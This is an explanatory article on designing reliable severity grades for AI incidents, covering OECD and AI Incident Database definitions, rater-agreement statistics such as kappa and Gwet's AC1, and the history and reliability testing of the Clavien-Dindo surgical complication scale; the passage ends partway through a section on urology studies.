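# How to build a reliable severity scale for AI incidents and model failures

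## What a severity grade is and how agreement between raters is measured

A severity scale sorts harmful events by how bad the harm was into a few ordered grades, such as minor, moderate and major. Surgeons have had one for postoperative complications since 1992. People who track harm from AI have several partial schemes but no common one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the frameworks of regulators and independent projects and found no standardised classification of AI incidents, which it suggests may limit how far companies, sectors and countries can compare the way they sort incoming cases.

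Without shared severity grades, it is hard to tell whether AI incidents are getting worse. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection that editors compile mostly from news reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted more than 1,200 incidents in it, 279 of them added since the start of 2025. In such a count, an unjustified account suspension counts the same as a death, so the total can rise while the harm falls. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its trend paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks how the share of press coverage moves between themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. These shares measure media attention and reflect harm only loosely.

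The same problem arises when comparing two systems. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn researchers against presenting incident counts as safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure, meaning how much people used each system. Adjusting for exposure would still not account for severity, since a driving system with ten scraped bumpers per million miles has the same incident rate as one with ten deaths per million miles. Investigators also need to rank incidents when they have, for example, forty new reports and time for only five. If the ranking follows private judgement, the next investigator may well pick a different five.

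### Incidents, near misses, hazards and model failures

The definition of an AI incident determines which events get a severity grade. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues found that the main definitions still conflicted a year later. They conflict mostly over events that could have caused harm but did not.

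The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm must be injury to health, including psychological harm; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal duties protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. A near miss, which would have caused harm but for chance or someone's intervention, counts as a hazard.

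Unlike the OECD, the AIID counts near misses as incidents. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. One early entry, for example, concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. The AIID classes harm that has yet to occur or be detected as an "issue". In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues plan to harmonise these issues with the OECD's hazards. That would bring the vocabularies closer, but near misses would still be incidents for the AIID and hazards for the OECD unless one of the two bodies reclassified them.

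Atherton and McGregor give a fairly strict test for near harm. The system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system must have stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the incident counts as near harm. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard stopped the robot.

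The AIID definition also differs from the OECD's in using the word "alleged". AIID editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true, whereas the OECD definition requires harm that actually happened. In practice the difference is smaller, because the OECD's monitor takes its cases from news outlets, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes a disclaimer that the OECD does not independently verify what they report.

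Model failure is a wider term than any of these. It means wrong or unwanted behaviour by an AI model, in testing or in use, whether or not it harmed anyone. A language model that invents a legal citation has failed even if the user deletes it. If a lawyer files the citation in court and the parties have to deal with it, the failure becomes part of an incident. The AIID's editors normally leave out benchmark failures, model errors and invented facts that stay inside testing or private drafting. An incident can also occur without any model failure, as when a fraudster clones a voice with a tool that works as its makers intended.

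The table sorts some cases under both schemes. The AIID column follows the editors' guide, while the OECD column applies the published definitions to events that Perset and Aranda do not discuss.

| Event | OECD | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
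| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not near harm |
| Researchers show that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Issue |
| A model invents a citation in a private draft that nobody uses | Hazard at most | Product error or issue |

A severity scale for OECD incidents can therefore start at the mildest actual harm, but one for AIID incidents also needs a grade for events in which nobody was harmed.

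### Severity, likelihood and reach

Severity is how bad the harm is, while Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Probability no longer matters when grading an incident, because the event has happened. A rater who gives a death a lower grade because such accidents are rare has graded risk instead of severity. Likelihood does matter for hazards, but it needs its own scale. Otherwise a remote chance of a catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance can get the same middling grade, and a reader cannot tell which of the two it stands for.

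Severity is also separate from reach, the number of people affected. A dosing error that kills one patient is more severe than a billing error that overcharges ten thousand customers by a dollar. Perset and Aranda's list of the dimensions of harm keeps severity apart from scope (whether the harm falls on an individual, a group or a whole society), geographic scale and reversibility. The graded terms they propose mix these dimensions somewhat. A "serious AI incident" involves death or serious harm, which is a matter of severity. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope, which depends heavily on how many people it affects. They also define "serious" largely by repeating the word (serious harm to health, serious harm to property) and leave each jurisdiction to decide what it means, so two careful raters could apply the definition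 and still disagree.

Reach is not a substitute for severity, though it is easier to count. Thousands of people may report that a chatbot is down, but the AIID's editors do not treat an outage as an incident because of its scale alone. Somebody has to document a consequential effect, such as an interruption of emergency care.

### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if it gives similar results under similar conditions. For severity grades, the main concern is inter-rater reliability, which is how much independent raters agree when grading the same case. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater grades the same case more than once. A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is how bad the harm is.

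A scale can be reliable without being valid. If raters graded each incident by the number of news articles about it, they would agree almost perfectly, but the grades would measure publicity rather than severity. If raters often disagree, though, the scale cannot be valid for individual cases, because when two raters give the same case different grades, at least one grade is wrong. The errors might still average out over many cases.

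Validity is also harder to test. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that it requires an external criterion, and that studies of image quality often have no reference standard and so concentrate on reliability. Severity of AI harm poses much the same problem, since no laboratory test can measure how bad a wrongful arrest is. Agreement between raters can be measured now, which makes it a sensible first test, but it is not sufficient on its own.

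Raters will disagree on some cases however good the scale is. They may see different facts in a case, or see the same facts but place the boundary between two grades differently. Paeth and colleagues report that, in work on CSET's harm taxonomy (a set of categories that annotators apply to AIID incidents), repeatedly revising the definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining variation partly to each annotator's cultural and personal experience.

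Raters must also grade separately for their agreement to be measured. If they discuss a case first and record one joint grade, the data won't show where they disagreed, and Geijer and colleagues warn that the more experienced rater may have more influence over the result. Correlation doesn't measure agreement, because if one rater always grades exactly one step higher than another, their grades correlate perfectly but never match.

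### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same grade. It is easy to understand and worth reporting, but *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, treats it as clearly inadequate alone, because raters will agree on some cases by chance. If two raters never read the files and each label nine cases in ten "minor" at random and the rest "major", they will both say "minor" on 81% of cases and both say "major" on 1%, giving 82% agreement by chance alone.

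Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could achieve beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and a negative value means that the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. With two grades, minor and major, the chance agreement is the share of cases that the first rater called minor times the share that the second rater called minor, plus the same product for major.

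Suppose two raters grade 100 cases as minor or major and agree on 90. Of the other 10, each rater calls 5 major that the other calls minor. In one such set, the raters agree on 45 minor and 45 major cases, so each has called 50 cases minor and 50 major. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

In another set, most cases are minor. The raters agree that 85 are minor and 5 are major, and they again disagree on 10. Each rater has called 90 cases minor and 10 major. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is nearly half what it was in the first set, even though the raters agree just as often.

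Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) is among the papers that recommend Gwet's AC1 to avoid it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumes that raters guess only on cases where the facts do not fit the instructions well, so they can agree by luck only on those cases. For two grades, AC1's chance agreement is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the share of cases in one of the grades, averaged over the two raters. In the even set this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In the skewed set it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

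| | Even mix | Skewed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say minor | 45 | 85 |
| Both raters say major | 45 | 5 |
| Disputed | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The same thing happens with real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), pairs of clinicians interviewed 67 psychiatric patients and decided which personality disorders each patient had. For antisocial personality disorder, one pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients, and both clinicians diagnosed it in only one. Kappa was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.87. Another pair assessed eight patients for avoidant personality disorder. They agreed that seven did not have it and disagreed on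 the eighth, which gave 88% agreement, an AC1 of 0.86 and a kappa of 0. These samples are tiny, and the standard error on the kappa of 0.44 was 0.33, so the values themselves mean little, but they show how much the two statistics can differ on the same ratings.

Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is the better measure, but kappa is more informative for some purposes. In the skewed set, at least one rater said "major" in 15 cases, and both did in only 5. If a major grade triggers an investigation, the raters disagreed about two thirds of the cases that either of them would have sent for investigation. The kappa of 0.44 reflects that disagreement, while the AC1 of 0.88 does not. AC1 gives a better idea of how often a second rater would agree with a typical grade. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting two or more measures, which ought to point in the same direction.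 Where they do not, the table of raw counts is probably the best guide.

### More than two raters, more than two grades

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, to larger groups. Each case is scored by the share of rater pairs that agree. If three of four raters say minor and one says major, three of the six pairs agree and the case scores 0.5. The average over all cases is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated by squaring each grade's share of all ratings and adding the results. Both figures then go into the same formula as for Cohen's kappa. The raters can differ from case to case, but each case needs the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can be used when some ratings are missing.

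Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the grades, as does the plain version of Cohen's. On a severity scale that throws away something important, since confusing minor with moderate is a smaller error than confusing minor with major. Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a penalty according to its size. With quadratic weights the penalty is the square of the number of steps between the two grades: 1 for one step, 4 for two, 9 for three. Then

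weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two raters use three grades on 100 cases, each calling 40 minor, 20 moderate and 40 major, and they agree on 80. Plain kappa is 0.69 however far apart the raters are on the other 20. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the number of steps between the two grades. If all 20 disagreements are one step apart, the average penalty is 0.2, against 1.6 expected by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.88. If all 20 are between minor and major, the average penalty is 0.8 and weighted kappa drops to 0.50. Weighted kappa gives a fuller account of agreement on an ordered scale, but it can also make the scale look better than plain kappa would, so readers need to know which one is reported. Gwet's AC1 also has a weighted counterpart, called AC2.

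Some studies instead report an intraclass correlation coefficient, one of a family of measures for raters' scores that usually also run from 0 to 1. The result depends on choices such as whether the raters represent a wider population and whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several. Geijer and colleagues think a reported value can't be understood unless the study states those choices.

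### Why agreement figures rarely compare across studies

The worked example implies that an agreement figure depends on the scale, the raters and the set of cases. Changing the cases changes the figure, even if the scale and the raters stay the same.

The mix of cases affects measured agreement, even when the grades stay the same. Hendriks, Balduzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Interobserver Variability in the International Study Group for Pancreatic Surgery (ISGPS)-Defined Complications*, asked four raters at each of 13 hospitals to grade complications in 30 of their own patients after pancreatic surgery. When the grades were "clinically serious" or "not", average agreement within hospitals was 84%. The researchers then left out the patients whom all the raters at a hospital had judged free of any complication, and agreement fell to 75%, although no grades had changed. Three of the hospitals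 had the same raw agreement, 80.6%, but their AC1 values were 0.64, 0.68 and 0.74 because the balance of serious and other cases differed between them.

The mix is likely to vary at least as much for AI incidents. A company's internal log may consist almost entirely of trivial errors, while Atherton and McGregor expect spectacular events to be overrepresented in the AIID. The same raters using the same scale could get a low kappa on the log and a high one on the database, and the difference would not show that they had rated the database more carefully. Geijer and colleagues say that kappa values from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. A published agreement figure therefore needs at least the name of the measure, any weights, the number of grades and the share of cases in each grade.

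The words that usually accompany these numbers do not solve the problem. The most common set comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who proposed it in 1977. Wongpakaran and colleagues set it beside two rivals:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor (below 0.40) |
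| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good up to 0.75, then excellent |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

A kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Fleiss's. Both scales are conventions, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that how much agreement is good enough depends on how the grades will be used. Moderate agreement might be enough to spot a broad trend over thousands of incidents, where individual errors partly cancel, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether a company has to report a particular event.

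The labels also do not transfer well from one statistic to another. Hendriks and colleagues apply them to AC1, which is common practice, but Geijer and colleagues consider this inappropriate because the kappa and AC1 scales do not mean the same thing. In the skewed example above, the same 100 pairs of grades would count as "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

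## How surgeons built a shared scale for complications

Surgeons have used their scale long enough to show which of its design choices survived. They started in much the same position as people who track AI incidents now. *Classification of Surgical Complications* (Dindo, Demartines and Clavien, 2004) cites a review that found, in 97 publications, 56 definitions of an anastomotic leak, which occurs where a surgeon has joined two parts of the gut. According to the literature review *Surgical Complications and Its Grading*, many attempts to classify complications before 1990 had failed to catch on. Some surgeons thought intuition was enough. *The Clavien–Dindo Classification of Surgical Complications* (Dindo, 2013) disagrees, arguing that a reporting system must leave little room for mistakes and subjective interpretation.

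### The scale of 1992

Pierre-Alain Clavien and two colleagues began by defining a complication as any deviation from the normal course after an operation, even one without symptoms. They excluded sequelae, which are inherent in the procedure, such as being unable to walk after a leg amputation. They also excluded failures to cure, such as when some of a tumour remains after an otherwise smooth operation.

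Their scale had four grades, one of them split in two:

| 1992 grade | Criterion | Place in the 2004 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No treatment beyond a few basic drugs | I |
| 2a | Medication only | II |
| 2b | An invasive procedure | III, or IV if life-threatening |
| 3 | Lasting disability or removal of an organ | No separate grade; a suffix marks disability |
| 4 | Death | V |

A hospital stay more than twice the median for the same operation was also enough to put a complication in grade 2.

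Bolliger, Kroehnert and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences with the standardized classification of surgical complications*, report that Clavien's team tried the scale on 650 gallbladder removals. The team later used it for liver transplants, and a few other groups adopted it, but Dindo and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that it was still not widely used. Katayama, Kurokawa and colleagues (2015), in *Extended Clavien-Dindo classification of surgical complications*, attribute this partly to the lack of a uniform definition of complications. Some surgeons recorded a temperature above 38 °C on two consecutive days, while others included complications during the operation or problems that appeared much later. Katayama and colleagues also say that surgeons had no system for grading severity, which is hard to reconcile with the existing scale's four grades. Dindo and colleagues add that nobody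 had tested the 1992 scale across countries and surgical cultures. Any of these problems could explain the poor uptake, and there is now no good way to tell which of them mattered.

The order of the grades was also odd in places, because Clavien's team graded most complications by treatment but used the lasting result for grade 3. A patient who needed a ventilator for lung failure was therefore in grade 2b, while a patient left hoarse by thyroid surgery could be ranked higher, in grade 3.

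### The seven grades of 2004

Dindo and colleagues kept treatment as the main criterion and redesigned the upper half of the scale. Invasive procedures got their own grade, III, which they divided by whether the patient needed a general anaesthetic. Life-threatening complications that need intermediate or intensive care became grade IV, above anything doctors can treat on an ordinary ward. Disability became the suffix "d", which a rater can add to any grade, so a hoarse voice no longer ranks above lung failure. They expected researchers with few cases to pool the subgroups, which the lettering makes easy.

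Most of the examples in the third column of the table below come from a questionnaire in *Perception of surgical complications among patients, nurses and physicians* (Slankamenac, Graf and colleagues, 2011). The last column shows how Katayama and colleagues define each grade for a leak from a join in the gut.

| Grade | What decides it | Example | A leak from a join in the gut |
|---|---|---|---|
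| I | Nothing beyond physiotherapy, opening an infected wound at the bedside, or drugs for nausea, fever, pain, fluid retention or salt balance | Low potassium; potassium by mouth | Small leak visible on imaging; no new treatment |
| II | Any other drug, a blood transfusion or full intravenous feeding | Irregular heartbeat; beta-blockers | Antibiotics, or feeding by tube or vein |
| IIIa | A surgical, endoscopic or radiological procedure without general anaesthesia | Collapsed lung; chest drain under local anaesthesia | New drain, placed with the help of imaging |
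| IIIb | The same under general anaesthesia | Acute bleeding; second operation | Operation to repair or bypass the join |
| IVa | Danger to life, intermediate or intensive care, one failing organ | Acute kidney failure; blood filtration | Organ failure, such as lungs that need a ventilator |
| IVb | As IVa, with several failing organs | Colon without blood supply; removal of bowel, support for the circulation, blood filtration | Sepsis or failure of several organs |
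| V | Death | Fatal bleeding after surgery | Death |
| Suffix "d" | The complication persists at discharge | Vocal cord paralysis after thyroid surgery | Tube or intravenous feeding continues at home |

Most of these boundaries are easy to check in a patient's notes. *Can we predict which patients are at risk of complications following surgery*, a clinical review, puts an irregular heartbeat in grade I if electrolytes correct it and in grade II if the patient needs a beta-blocker or digoxin. In the review, grades IIIa and IIIb both include a blood clot around the brain that surgeons have to remove, presumably because the two grades differ only in the anaesthetic.

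Strokes are harder to grade. Dindo and colleagues put complications of the central nervous system in grade IV because many of these patients die and evidence at the time favoured intensive care for them. The definition itself, however, covers life-threatening complications that require such care, "including" those of the central nervous system. Katayama and colleagues grade a stroke by its treatment, as they do any other complication, so a stroke that needs only observation is grade I. The British Association of Urological Surgeons' version, *Grading of Surgical Complications*, excludes transient ischaemic attacks, or "mini-strokes", from grade IV. A rater could defend more than one grade for a mild stroke, depending on which text they used.

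### Why treatment decides the grade

The main argument for grading complications by their treatment was that treatment is better recorded. Dindo and colleagues observed that hospital notes often describe a complication poorly, while doctors and nurses both document what they did about it. Someone grading old cases can usually find out whether a patient had antibiotics or a second operation, even if nobody wrote down how ill the patient looked. Grading by treatment also makes it harder to play a complication down. A surgeon may call a leak "small", but if the patient went back to the operating theatre under general anaesthetic, the grade is at least IIIb.

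The authors gave two further reasons. Treatment is itself a burden, since anaesthetics, blood thinners and antibiotics can cause stress and further illness. They also argued that doctors should choose the least invasive or expensive treatment that works. If they do, the treatment is a fair guide to how bad the complication was. But the authors concede that surgeons treat the same abdominal abscess with antibiotics, a drain or another operation, depending on their judgement and what the hospital has available.

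They dropped length of stay because it reflects the hospital as well as the patient. Under the 1992 rule, two patients with identical complications could get different grades because one hospital discharged people sooner. Figures for the median stay also vary greatly between centres, and don't exist for every operation. Bolliger and colleagues cite a study of nearly half a million coronary bypass operations in 587 US hospitals, in which stays varied for unexplained reasons even after adjusting for patients' risk factors.

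Cost failed for a similar reason, since hospitals had no uniform way of accounting for what a complication cost. Ranking by cost can also put cases in the wrong order, because death, the worst outcome for the patient, may be one of the least expensive for the hospital.

Leaving out quality of life was a harder choice, and the surgeons call the patient's perspective "obviously crucial". But how patients perceive a complication depends on their character, what the doctor told them and how ill they were before. Somebody whose health has improved dramatically after a liver transplant may tolerate a complication that would upset a patient after a hernia repair. Measuring quality of life properly is also a lot of work (one common questionnaire, the SF-36, covers eight dimensions of health), and the surgeons wanted a scale simple enough for routine use. They thought it impossible to merge the views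 of doctors, patients and payers into one grade, because these views correlate poorly.

They added the suffix "d" for patients' sake, but people often leave it off. BAUS does not routinely record it, and Bolliger and colleagues omitted it to make grading easier. Katayama and colleagues put damage to the nerve that controls the vocal cords in grade I if it needs only observation. Without the suffix, a patient who may stay hoarse for life gets the same grade as one who took potassium for a few days.

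### The test on 6,336 patients

To test the new grades, Dindo and colleagues applied them to 6,336 patients who had elective general surgery at their hospital in Zurich between 1988 and 1997. The hospital had collected the data as the cases occurred. Of these patients, 16.4% had at least one complication.

| Grade | Share of patients | Median stay (days) | Range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complication | 83.6% | 7 | 1–28 |
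| I | 7.4% | 14 | 1–44 |
| II | 4.2% | 17 | 1–68 |
| IIIa | 0.8% | 20 | 5–59 |
| IIIb | 4.0% | 23 | 4–137 |
| IVa | 1.6% | 26 | 2–74 |
| IVb | 0.7% | 53 | 14–175 |
| V | 1.2% | 18 | 1–81 |

The shares for grades I to V add up to 19.9%, more than the 16.4% of patients who had any complication, presumably because some had complications in more than one grade. Only each patient's worst complication counted in the length-of-stay analysis.

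The median hospital stay rose at every step from no complication to grade IVb, and the correlation between grade and stay was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The surgeons had just dropped length of stay from the grade definitions. They argued that it was a poor measure for comparing hospitals but a reasonable one within a single hospital, and theirs had no policy of early discharge until 2000. Dropping it also made the test fairer, because under the 1992 rule a long stay could itself raise the grade, which would have guaranteed part of the correlation.

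The result is decent evidence that the grades are in the right order for burden of care, but weaker evidence that they measure how bad a complication was for the patient. Second operations and intensive care take time, so length of stay would probably rise with grade even if the grades captured only the intensity of treatment. The steps between grades are also unequal. The median stay rises by three days at a time from grade I to grade IVa, then by 27 days to grade IVb, a group of only about 44 patients. The ranges overlap heavily too, with one patient in grade IVa staying two days and one in grade I staying 44. Patients who died had a median stay of 18 days, between those of grades II and IIIa, because death cut their stay short, so a scale based on length of stay would have placed many of those deaths among the milder complications.

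In the study, complications of every grade were also more frequent after complex operations, such as those on the liver or pancreas, than after simple ones such as hernia repairs. This is reassuring but not very informative, because harder operations would probably show more complications under almost any sensible scheme.

To test reliability, the authors sent 14 written cases to ten centres around the world, where 144 surgeons graded about 90% of them correctly. The 1992 scale had lacked acceptance, but in the same survey 90% of the surgeons said they would support using the new classification in their own practice.

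Bolliger and colleagues later repeated the comparison between grade and length of hospital stay on a general surgical ward in Vienna, where the patients were sicker. They reviewed discharge letters for 463 operations and graded the 58 complications they found. The mean stay was 5.4 days without a complication, 11.0 at grade I, 13.9 at II, 16.6 at IIIa, 19.3 at IIIb and 45.8 at IVa, though the last figure comes from five patients. Stay rose with grade, as it had in Zurich, which is useful confirmation because none of the scale's inventors took part. The correlation between grade and stay was 0.51, so grade accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in stay.

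### Whether patients and nurses see the same order

Surgeons had designed the scale, and patients might have ranked the complications differently. Clavien, Barkun and colleagues tested this in *The Clavien-Dindo classification of surgical complications* (2009), a review after five years of use. They showed patients, nurses and physicians 30 scenarios, each illustrating one grade, and perceived severity rose with the grade in all three groups. Slankamenac and colleagues then ran a larger study, using the 2009 work as a pilot.

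The researchers started with 161 complications of abdominal surgery. Five senior surgeons scored each for frequency and relevance, and the researchers kept the five with the highest combined scores in each grade from I to IVb. They described each of these in plain terms, with its treatment and consequences. Then 227 patients, 143 nurses and 245 physicians rated every description from 0 (not severe at all) to 100 (extremely severe) without seeing the complication's grade.

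| Grade | Median rating | Middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | 10–30 |
| II | 40 | 31–53 |
| IIIa | 50 | 40–60 |
| IIIb | 70 | 60–75 |
| IVa | 85 | 80–90 |
| IVb | 95 | 90–100 |

The medians generally follow the order of the scale, but grades II and IIIa are close together. A bleeding ulcer got a median of 50 whether doctors treated it with drugs and blood transfusions (II) or through an endoscope (IIIa). Wound infections were an exception to the order. Closing the wound is grade IIIa under local anaesthetic and IIIb under general anaesthetic, but both scenarios got a median of 40, while every other IIIb scenario got 70. Raters seem to have thought that the type of anaesthetic made no difference to the severity of a wound infection.

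Patients and physicians differed by 8.7 points on average. Slankamenac and colleagues conclude that this difference is not clinically relevant because it is below their threshold of 10. But their plan described a difference of 5 to 10 points as potentially important and in need of further investigation, so the claim that the two groups see severity alike is slightly too strong.

A larger limitation is that each scenario told the raters what treatment the patient needed, and treatment determines the grade. The study therefore shows that people consider complications worse when they need heavier treatment, which could have turned out otherwise. It can't show whether the raters would have ranked the complications in the same order if they had known only how much the patient suffered.

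### Rules for the difficult cases

A scale this general leaves gaps, and surgeons have filled them in several ways. The Japan Clinical Oncology Group, a network that runs cancer trials, had surgeons from nine specialties write out the grades for 72 common complications. Two problems prompted the work, according to Katayama and colleagues. Investigators used different names for the same event, such as "ileus" and "small bowel obstruction", so nobody could count either accurately. The general rules also did not cover some common treatments, such as a tube to relieve a blocked bowel. The Japanese criteria assign grade II to a tube into the stomach and grade IIIa to a longer one into the intestine. Two raters who follow this rule will give the same grade, although the line is somewhat arbitrary. Katayama and colleagues more or less admit this when they say that the grading rests on the group's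 members' opinions and experience.

Other specialties changed the definitions themselves. *Modified Clavien-Dindo Classification for Adverse Events in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery* describes a version for heart surgery that allows drugs for blood pressure and heart rhythm in grade I, because nearly every heart patient gets them. This makes sense within heart surgery, but the same drug for the same arrhythmia can then be grade I after heart surgery and grade II after bowel surgery, so the grades are no longer comparable across specialties. The Japanese group avoided this problem by adding detail under the general rules without changing them.

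Clavien's group has also kept the general rules, and has occasionally collected hard cases and decided how to grade them. For the 2009 review, seven centres that already used the scale graded 11 difficult scenarios, with 89% agreement, and the group used the results to clarify unclear situations. It saw no reason to change the principle of the classification, but it wanted surgeons to stop writing "minor" and "major", which a third of the publications still used and which have no fixed meaning.

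The most recent round is Abbassi, Pfister and colleagues (2024), in *Milestones in Surgical Complication Reporting*. They asked 163 surgeons from different countries to grade complications in 20 difficult scenarios independently, and 89 replied. According to the protocol, *The Anniversary Study* (Abbassi, Pfister and colleagues, 2023), the scenarios came from cases that had repeatedly caused arguments at hospital conferences in Zurich, along with some that earlier surveys had failed to settle. A core group of five then discussed the replies and wrote a recommendation for each problem:

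- If one complication needs several interventions, raters should count each of them.
- If one complication leads to another, both count.
- Complications that arose before the patient's referral count.
- Complications that surgeons expect after the operation, or that have nothing to do with it, also count.
- An invasive diagnostic procedure that finds nothing is not a complication.

All the events that count also go into the Comprehensive Complication Index, which scores a patient's combined complications from 0 to 100.

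Several of these rules reduce the number of judgements raters have to make. If unrelated events count anyway, raters don't have to decide whether surgery caused a heart attack the following week. But this makes the grades somewhat less valid. In the Vienna study, most of the six deaths in grade V resulted from the progression of the patients' cancer, and a reader who took them for deaths from surgical complications would be badly misled. The rule on expected complications also appears to narrow the old exclusion of sequelae, since Bolliger and colleagues quote the original definition of complications as "unexpected events not intrinsic to the procedure". The rule on diagnostic procedures, by contrast, reduces what counts as a complication. Without it, an exploratory operation that found nothing wrong could count as grade IIIb merely because the patient was under general anaesthetic.

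Experts made the recommendations, drawing on a survey but not deciding by its majority. The protocol names five of the study's authors as the core group, Clavien among them, and they invited surgeons from their own network. A small group can produce rules that are consistent with each other, which 89 separate replies would not. Finding out whether the rules make other surgeons agree more often would take a new round of independent grading.

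### Wide use, incomplete reporting

Abbassi and colleagues counted 1,327 randomised trials that had chosen the classification, the index or both to measure complications by July 2023, with more than 200 new ones a year. In their protocol, they write that the 2004 paper has over 27,000 citations and is the most cited article in surgery. The first version of the scale had attracted little interest. The 2004 paper presented revised grades, a test of them abroad and a survey asking surgeons whether they would use them, so the scale's later success can't be attributed to any single change.

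Many of these users publish only part of what the scale records. Only a third of the published trials, 335 of them, gave the complete range of grades with all subgrades. (335 is a quarter of 1,327, so the third presumably leaves out trials without published results.) About half of the studies in the 2009 review had also used a contracted form. Suppose two trials each report that 10% of patients had a complication of grade III or higher. In one, all of these patients needed a drain under local anaesthetic, and in the other, half of them died. The published figures are identical, so nobody who later pools the trials can recover the difference from them.

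## How well surgeons agree when they use the scale

Published agreement figures for the 2004 scale, which surgeons call the Clavien-Dindo classification, range from below 0.4 to above 0.9. Its originators reported good agreement, but several independent teams, most of them in urology, found much less. The results differ partly because the teams chose different cases and measured agreement in different ways, and partly because the scale has a few weak points.

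### The originators' own tests

In the 2004 survey by Dindo and colleagues, surgeons graded 90% of the written cases correctly. The share ranged from 87% among the Asian surgeons to 93% in Argentina and Australia. Interns and residents did about as well as board-certified surgeons, who usually had at least ten years' experience.

An answer counted as "correct" if it matched the grade chosen by the scale's designers, so the share of correct answers is not the rate at which two surgeons agreed with each other. If each surgeon is right on 90% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 81%. They will agree more often than that if many surgeons make the same mistake on the same case. The survey therefore suggests that two surgeons would agree on at least four cases in five, which is a good result.

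The 2009 review by Clavien and colleagues found 89% agreement even on difficult scenarios. The participating centres already used the scale routinely, so the result is weaker evidence of how well surgeons would agree if they had only just read the definitions.

In *The Clavien-Dindo Classification of Surgical Complications is Not a Statistically Reliable System* (2016), other researchers repeated the 2004 survey with cases from children's urology, keeping to the original method as far as they could. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, below the 0.667 they treated as the minimum. Agreement was particularly poor on the suffix "d" for disability, which had an alpha of 0.27. Without it, the overall alpha rose to 0.63, still slightly below the minimum. Only 40 people completed the survey, so the exact values are uncertain, but a 15-point drop in accuracy is hard to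 attribute to chance. It suggests that a good score on one set of cases does not guarantee a good score on another.

### Lower figures from urology

In Poland, 171 urologists and trainees at nine centres graded nine typical complications just after a presentation of the scale. *Interobserver variability of Clavien-Dindo scoring in urology* (2014) reports a kappa of 0.45 and an agreement rate of 69%. That rate appears to be the average share of respondents who chose the most common grade. If so, two respondents picked at random would have agreed only about half the time, which is consistent with the low kappa.

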